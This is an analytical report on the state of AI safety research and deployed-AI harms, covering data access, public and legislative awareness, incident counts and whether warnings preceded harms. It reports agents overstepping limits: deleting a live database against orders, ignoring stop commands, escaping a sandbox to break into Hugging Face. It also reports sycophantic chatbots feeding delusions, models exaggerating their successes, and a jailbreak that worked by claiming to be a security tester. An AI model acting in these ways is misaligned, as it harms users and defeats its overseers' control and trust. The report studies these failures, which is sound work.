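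That selection makes sense for studying how a delusion develops, but researchers can't use the 19 cases to estimate how common such delusions are or to identify which features distinguish a harmful conversation from a harmless one. They can estimate a rate from Anthropic's logs, but they see each conversation in isolation, so they usually can't tell what happened to the person over the following months.

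### Why outsiders lack the data

A developer has its users' conversations, its internal incident reports and its records of how each version of a model performed. Outside researchers mostly have news stories, incident databases and a few public collections of chats, some of them old. Strauss and colleagues think it is rational for companies to withhold their data. Detailed logs could help competitors, and they could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, which plaintiffs could use in lawsuits. When companies do work with academics, they often restrict access tightly and require approval before publication.

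Interviews by Reuel and colleagues with ten people at model developers support part of this explanation. One said companies had become reluctant to report their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often happened only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are a small sample, but the interviewees had little reason to invent an unflattering account of their own industry. Other gaps exist because nobody has a reliable way to evaluate privacy and several other subjects.

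Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing chatbot conversations, though it is also a convenient excuse for withholding them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names from a long conversation may not be enough to hide who wrote it. Independent researchers face the same problem with their own data. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* does not release the accounts it collected, and other researchers must apply for access even to the coded data.

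### Proposals for access, and what exists

Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access, with more data for people who accept more obligations. Companies with high-risk products would provide feeds of event logs, records of how the system handled each request, and details of the model version involved. The logs would be protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person's data barely changes the results. Verified academics could get limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed.

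Academics would need large samples. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, 10,000 conversations would contain about eight with a severe potential to distort reality. Differential privacy would make the research harder still, because it hides individuals, and a study of someone's slide into delusion is about an individual. Samples and differential privacy are both better suited to research on common problems, such as bias, than to research on rare and severe ones. For rare and severe problems, it might be more practical for companies to run an outsider's analysis on their own logs and release only the totals. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their models, so other developers could already do the same study.

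**Legal protection**, or a safe harbour, is meant to reduce the fear of lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues want to protect both the companies that share data and the researchers who probe their products. They compare this with the rules for banks, which must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued over reports made in good faith. Brundage and colleagues describe lower penalties or immunity for a company that finds its own violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and fixes it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The protection needs to be broad enough that companies stop hiding problems, but not so broad that people harmed by a product may lose their best chance of compensation.

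Duties to monitor and report are the most advanced. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the European code of practice for general-purpose models and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology call for monitoring after release. But a developer can monitor its product without sharing the results. Illinois will also require reports of critical incidents, but its law deals mainly with catastrophic risks, so a single user's mental breakdown would probably not have to be reported.

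In late 2026, outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish and the data users choose to donate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April that practices such as activity logs, channels for user feedback and coordinated reports of flaws were applied inconsistently and seldom standardised. Safe harbours were still a proposal when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January. Tiered access needs even more work. Much of the software for it exists, because companies already record this information for their own use, but somebody would have to accredit the auditors, verify the academics and make the companies take part.

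### The case for laboratory work

Laboratory work also protects users to a large extent, which makes a low share of research on deployed systems less worrying. Training a model to refuse a dangerous request helps everyone who later uses it, and a red-teaming study can lead to a fix before anyone gets hurt. Delaney and colleagues note that training on feedback from people or other AI systems is reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from giving offensive answers. None of this work has to involve a live product, so the number of papers on deployed systems is a poor measure of how much researchers do for users.

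Laboratory research can also identify a problem before anyone measures it in use. In 2023 a team that included Mrinank Sharma, later the lead author of the log study, found that human feedback can teach models sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Strauss and colleagues list that work among the exceptions to the neglect of deployment. Two years later, Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations and found that sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs. The laboratory work had identified the mechanism correctly, but it couldn't show that the problem would be concentrated in conversations about relationships or that it would often get worse as a conversation went on.

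Researchers studying the most severe harms have to rely on dangerous-capability tests and other laboratory work, because there is no evidence from use for disasters that have never happened, and waiting for it would be indefensible. Strauss and colleagues are dismissive of this work, which they attribute partly to an ideology that puts speculative dangers ahead of present ones. Their counts of what companies publish can't establish motives, though, and the high number of company papers on hallucinations fits commercial motives better than ideological ones. Evidence from use can still be relevant to severe harms, because investigators who watch for misuse may catch a failed attempt.

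The argument from severity doesn't apply to addiction, delusion or bad medical advice. These harms happen often enough to study, and some develop over weeks of use, which a short laboratory test can't reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the more mundane example of an AI agent that relies on outdated information, a problem that may become apparent only once people are using the agent.

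Better laboratory tests for such harms will also need data from use. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, argues that such tests should reflect long conversations with vulnerable people. Existing general collections of chat logs don't capture these conversations well. The companies have far more of them than anyone else, so even researchers who study this kind of harm in the laboratory have a reason to want the companies to open their logs.

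## Who outside the field knows about the research?

Most safety research has an effect only when someone outside the field uses it, such as an engineer choosing a training method or a legislator drafting a rule. Other AI researchers see much of it, and American lawmakers began seeking out safety researchers in 2026. Almost nobody has measured what the public knows about the research. Polls on worry about AI don't measure this, because someone who fears a rogue AI after watching a film may never have heard that anyone studies how to prevent one.

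### Other AI researchers

In ETO's broad count, safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and these averages include citations from other safety researchers as well as from everyone else. The data also end before most of the growth in frontier safety papers. They are decent evidence that scientists read safety work in the broad sense, but weak evidence that they read about scheming or control.

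Anyone who follows the main AI conferences can come across frontier safety papers. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of them appeared at the seven machine learning and language conferences in their study, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. The seven technical conferences also published 97.5% of all the papers in the study, so this split is not evidence that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences. Safety papers made up 3.7% of the programme at the ethics conferences and 3.1% at the others. Still, a researcher who followed only the ethics conferences would have seen about ten safety papers a year.

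Safety and ethics researchers can miss each other's work even when they share a conference. Only 8.8% of safety papers use any of the vocabulary of ethics research, such as "bias" or "fairness". Silva and Oduro list several papers which found that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialized users. These papers are presented as ethics research, so an engineer who builds safeguards and searches only for safety papers could miss evidence that the safeguards hurt people.

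### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those with at least one safety or ethics keyword, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both (9.5%) as mixed. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

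The strongest evidence of a divide is that 83.1% of collaborations in this network were between people in the same field. The two fields are similar in size, so the figure would be about half if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field.

Of the 4,564 people with two or more papers, 51% had a mixed record, although a single paper with one keyword from each list is enough to make a record mixed. Roytburg and Miller report percentages for safety researchers (73.5%), ethics researchers (68.2%) and everyone together (83.1%) that fit each other exactly if the calculation has only two groups. They therefore probably either assigned each mixed author to one group or left those authors out. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes people who work on both safety and ethics.

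Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which is true whether or not the fields are separate. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

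Co-authorship can also understate awareness, since a safety researcher can read ethics papers every week without writing one with an ethicist. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations, which would come closer to measuring who reads whom, but judged them too noisy. Their safety class includes robustness work on narrow systems, so the divide between ethics and frontier safety could be wider or narrower than the one they measured.

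### Lawmakers and officials

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments easy access to the research. Hearings and bills are better evidence that governments use the research, since a government can receive a report and ignore it.

In the US Congress, interest grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses at a hearing in June, before the incident: executives from Google and a security company, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, three of the five witnesses came from safety organisations or were known for their warnings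 about AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The hearings were in different chambers and covered different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Painter told the senators that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong, and several senators supported him (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The chairman, Josh Hawley, spent much of the hearing on a different idea, that AI developers should be liable for faulty products like any other manufacturer, which a senator can believe without having read any safety research.

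It is harder to judge how much the senators understood. In his newsletter, thezvi, the safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who thought that most of them clearly understood terms such as "misalignment" and "chain of thought monitoring", which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. One senator asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from building their own successors. But the observer was delighted by the hearing, and a sceptic might have been less impressed by the same questions.

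The newsletter also relays an account from Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September, about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one. They asked questions such as how much time was left, and he had the impression they were asking for the first time. Reading the book had made another representative, Greg Casar, concerned about extinction. If these cases are typical, lawmakers learn about the field from popular books and conversations, and few of them see the papers.

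Bills contain some of the field's language but are poor evidence of where it came from. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario". In the bill, the term covers a model that takes a risky action its developer didn't intend, a much broader meaning than it has in safety research. The drafters could have got the phrase from a paper, a briefing or a newspaper.

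Sometimes a legislator asks for the research. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four refused at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan is planning hearings on the results. Red-teaming of this kind, on products in use, can influence politics more directly than almost any conference paper because the person who commissioned it can act on it.

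### What the public has heard

Pollsters often ask Americans how they feel about AI, but no 2026 poll appears to measure what people know about safety research, such as who does it or what it has found.

The closest measure is a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), which found that 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. It also found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Safety researchers have good evidence against that claim, including tests in which models secretly broke rules. But someone who disagrees with it may have learned that it's wrong from a chatbot that ignored instructions, so even this question can't separate knowledge of the research from ordinary experience.

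Other survey questions are about AI in general. In March 2026, 45% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. People often misjudge their own knowledge, but they did not feel better informed after another year of AI news. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave respondents an "AI knowledge score" and found that high scorers were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to develop it. This score doesn't measure awareness of the safety field.

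People can miss even prominent news about AI companies. In February 2026, a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. A typical interpretability paper gets far less coverage than that dispute did.

Public attention to AI rose in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes how his claims intensified an argument that disclosures about rogue agents had already started. According to figures from the pollster David Shor, reproduced in Mowshowitz's newsletter, the importance voters attach to AI then rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level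 with crime.

The polls that followed recorded a lot of worry:

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI completely |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% say AI is developing too fast, and 8% too slowly |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of many lost jobs and 33% of human extinction |

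The wording of a question can change the answer a lot. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", while 33% saw a high risk of extinction in a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It takes much less confidence to say that AI could pose a threat than to say that the risk of extinction is high. Most of these questions also have no earlier results to compare with, so the polls can't show how much of the worry was new. Some of it was older, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the fear of job losses as long-standing. In a Bentley–Gallup poll, too, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the previous year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives no sign that this rise was a reaction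 to one event.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, was among the people interviewed for the AP-NORC story. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he talks about self-driving trucks taking his job and about the film *Terminator*. He has a clear view of what could go wrong that doesn't depend on safety research.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

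When the public hears from the safety field, the subject is often extinction. Critics argue that this draws attention, talent and money away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disagrees with the editors. A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract British policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

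The claim could be about what individuals care about or what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

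One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

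The headlines about catastrophe did make people take catastrophe more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If distraction were at work, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. This is what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
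|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses, and some will look significant by chance. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what critics predict, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, is in the direction critics predict, but its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person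 rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The drop was probably due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small distraction effect.

The experiment also doesn't test part of the critics' concern. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction has less room for one about biased hiring software, but the experiment compared people who read headlines with a control group that read nothing. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, since raising one rating didn't require lowering the other. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from seeing months of coverage.

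The polls from October 2026, taken after weeks of public argument about extinction, give a rough check under more realistic conditions. They suggest that people can worry about both extinction and job losses. About twice as many Americans saw a high risk of mass job losses as saw a high risk of human extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers.

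Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the experiments support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

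The evidence on institutions is mixed. The number of AI ethics papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, so ethics research grew during the boom in safety papers, though it might have grown faster without the boom. Company safety frameworks fit the critics' account better. Most have no threshold at which discrimination triggers action, and Silva and Oduro name only NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias from its scope in 2026, and Illinois passed its law on catastrophic risk without the child safety duties in an earlier bill. But none of these cases shows that concern about catastrophe caused the omission. A company might have left discrimination out of its framework anyway, because other laws and teams already deal with it.

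The same problem applies to funding. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025, but this took money from work on discrimination or privacy only if it would otherwise have funded that work. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and might well have spent the money there instead.

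## When do harms from deployed AI appear, and did the research come first?

The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, collects documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the database's total for 2025 as 362 incidents, up from 233 for 2024 and under 100 a year until 2022. The database has grown faster since. Its editors number incidents in the order they add them, and the latest number rose by 210 between the end of July and mid-November 2026, to 1828. They added about 60 entries a month in that period, up from 49 a month between May and July.

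### What the incident counts measure

Human editors review each submission to the database, which makes the records fairly reliable but also means the count depends on what the editors have time to look for. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through the local press for other incidents. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet it accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents added from May to July. Many entries also concern old incidents, such as a newly added one about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and Stanford HAI adds that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

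Totals for past years also change. TechRound (2026) reports 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, 16 fewer than the AI Index. It says 179 of the 346 involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts with a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority label becomes the event's final label. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to count as a separate event,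 so a long-running scandal can inflate the total.

This method finds far more incidents. The AI Index gives a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The full list in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), about 17,000 entries, also includes hazards, some of which are only opinions. In September 2026 it listed a speech by the head of the Australian bank ANZ about possible job cuts, and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. Both fit the definition of a hazard on a generous reading of "could plausibly lead to", but neither is evidence that an AI system did anything.

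Even with perfect records, a rising count would be hard to interpret, because it depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. Nobody has good figures for the share recorded, and it probably rose, since journalists now look for such stories.

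One way around this is to measure incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, according to the monitor's own page, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, calls it stable. But much AI news is about share prices and product launches, so a boom in business coverage would lower the share even if AI were causing just as much harm.

The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey avoided relying on press reports by surveying business leaders about AI incidents at their own organisations. The share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence of a real increase at the affected firms, though they may have become better at noticing incidents. Together, the survey and the other records support the claim that the number of harms is growing, but they don't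 show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. They also can't show whether researchers foresaw a harm, so answering that question requires looking at particular harms.

### Chatbots that flatter their users

Sycophancy is a well-documented example of a warning that came before the harm. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote that training models on human approval could produce "sycophants", which do whatever earns approval. In December 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested language models for this by describing an imaginary user to each model and then asking for its opinion. The largest models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. In 2023 Sharma and others traced the behavior to human feedback.

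On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. Users posted alarming examples within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. This mechanism is very close to the one in the 2023 paper.

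OpenAI also explained why it missed the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users went well, and none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already working on emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The knowledge therefore existed outside the company and to some extent inside it, but nobody had turned it into a test that could stop a launch.

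The public examples from those three days show dangerous agreement but no proven injuries, so the episode was mostly a hazard in the OECD's sense. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. Atherton's list includes cases from February and March 2025, before the update, in which ChatGPT reportedly fed someone's delusions. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, complained to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

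### Emotional dependence and self-harm

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the ELIZA chatbot in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Very little research on emotional dependence followed until companies were selling companion chatbots. Replika launched in 2017, and Laestadius and colleagues published a study of posts by its users in December 2022. Some users felt responsible for the chatbot's feelings and kept using it despite the damage to their mental health. People had been using Replika for five years by then, so the study documented harm already occurring.

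Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with one of them, and his mother sued that October. The company made several safety changes after the lawsuit, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, as The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports.

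Research has since begun to catch up. The AI Index describes a study that sorted the harms in over 35,000 conversation excerpts shared by Replika users into six categories, including harassment and self-inflicted harm. Another team wrote 368 prompts that invite a chatbot to act as a companion. The four models it tested encouraged the relationship more often than they set limits on it. Most AI safety frameworks still leave out harms of this kind because they were designed for problems such as false or toxic answers. Company research on attachment was rare or absent before 2025.

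State governments have moved faster than the frameworks. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT earns users' trust by being agreeable, then reinforces delusions and encourages self-harm and violence. Reuters' *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) calls this the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. The states want penalties and changes to the product. They also make a request that is unusual in a consumer protection case, asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

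Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), the state cites tests that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, ran on the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The chatbot offered no help in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. This is one of the few claims in the lawsuits that outsiders could check by repeating the test.

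McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman answered the October suits by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers. The company also says that 90% of teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity, which would still leave a large number of teenagers who use it for other things.

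### Allegations are not established causes

Of the nine state lawsuits from October and November, the eight from October share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As evidence, those eight are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate ones. No court has ruled on them.

When someone dies after a conversation with a chatbot, there are several separate questions: whether the chatbot gave the alleged advice, whether the person acted on it, whether acting on it caused the death, and whether the person would have done the same without the chatbot. Even when the answers are clear, a court can still find the company legally responsible or not.

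Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o first recommended that she see a doctor, then drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication. Journalists have seen chat records in which it told her not to worry, which are good evidence of what the model told her. A low level of the drug in her blood suggests that she acted on the advice. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which is more likely when seizures are uncontrolled but also kills people who take their medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) points out that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

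Other cases are weaker. A North Carolina man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI quotes appalling messages from chatbots, but it isn't clear how those conversations were produced, and a worried parent or an investigator can get a chatbot to say things that a typical teenager would never see.

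OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and blames any harm on his "misuse" of the product. That is a legal position, not a scientific finding, and a product that children use heavily ought to be safe even when a distressed child misuses it. But answering the scientific question of causation would take trials or long-term studies of users, and almost none exist. Legal settlements don't answer it either, because companies settle for many reasons and usually admit no fault.

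### AI-assisted hacking

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by a group led by Miles Brundage, forecast that AI would take over much of the skilled labour in cyberattacks, so that attackers could hit more targets with the same staff. Language models could not yet do any of that work. In February 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had broken into 11 of 15 deliberately vulnerable test websites without human help.

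Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a programming agent, in February 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In mid-September it noticed further suspicious activity, and in November it reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, with people stepping in at a few decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

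Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims over about ten days. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details, which slowed the attackers. Several outside security experts complained that the company had not released enough technical detail to verify its claims. The complaint is reasonable, though a company has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing misuse of its own product.

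Similar reports have followed from other sources. Atherton's list includes two reported incidents from July 2026. Ransomware run by a language model reportedly attacked a company's database, and an intruder reportedly used AI to break into a business's cloud systems for extortion. The Claude case showed that a plausible story can get a model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers had studied this weakness thoroughly for years but had no reliable fix. That makes it a different kind of failure from the flattering update, which a simple test would probably have caught.

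### Agents that exceed their authority

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016, described what can go wrong when a designer gives an AI system a goal that leaves something out. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't cover the vase. In September 2023 Ruan and colleagues tested language model agents for the same problem, using another model to simulate the agents' tools. Even the safest agent made a potentially serious mistake in about 24% of the test cases, which the researchers had chosen to be risky.

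The programming company Replit launched an agent in September 2024. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer recovered the data, and within days Replit began separating test databases from live ones. That precaution is ordinary practice in software engineering and did not come from AI safety research.

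Agents gained more independence in 2026, and their mistakes became harder to contain. In February an agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and reportedly ignored her commands to stop. In July agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. In late October agents belonging to Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during an alignment evaluation. At least the first attempt took place without Epoch's approval or any warning. Trajectory's agents ran on publicly available models.

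In the last two cases, tests meant to prevent harm caused it, which makes it harder to separate research from deployment. These cases also show that identifying a problem a decade in advance is not enough to prevent it. *Concrete Problems* suggested lines of research, but none has produced a reliable way to make an agent respect unwritten limits. Engineers can restrict what an agent can access, but this makes the agent less useful, and the Hugging Face incident shows that the restrictions can fail.

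### Help with biological weapons

Research on AI and biological weapons has preceded any documented harm. In June 2023 Soice and colleagues at MIT reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to gather worrying information about potential pandemic agents within an hour. Since then developers have tested their models for this risk before release. OpenAI's o3 outscored experts on the virology test described earlier. Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice.

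The best evidence on whether such help works comes from Hong and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

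This is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and better ones are available in late 2026. Its participants were novices, while an attacker may have more experience.

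People may have tried to carry out an attack even though none has occurred. According to a summary in the OECD's monitor, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. A language model wrote the summary, so it is better treated as a lead than as a source. The safeguards worked if the blocked users gave up, but those users may instead have moved to a model with weaker safeguards, and the absence of an attack so far is consistent with either.

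### How long was the warning?

The table gives the first general warning and the first study that observed the failure in actual chatbots, models or agents. Others might choose different starting points, but the study dates are easier to defend than the warning dates. The harm in each column is a well-known case, not necessarily the first. People had reported harm from flattery, dependence and hacking before the dates shown, so the intervals are longer than the actual warning time.

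| | Flattery | Dependence | Hacking | Agents | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | September 2021 | 1976 | February 2018 | June 2016 | June 2023 |
| First direct study | December 2022 | December 2022 | February 2024 | September 2023 | June 2023 |
| Deployment | April 2025 (update) | September 2022 (Character.AI) | February 2025 (Claude Code) | September 2024 (Replit) | November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
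| Well-known case | April 2025 (mostly a hazard) | February 2024 (alleged) | September 2025 | July 2025 | None known |
| Main response | April 2025 | November 2025 | September 2025 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
| **General warning to case** | 3 years 7 months | 48 years | 7 years 7 months | 9 years 1 month | None after 3 years 5 months |
| **Direct study to case** | 28 months | No warning: the study recorded existing harm | 19 months | 22 months | None after 41 months |
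| **Deployment to case** | Days | 17 months | 7 months | 10 months | None after 4 years |
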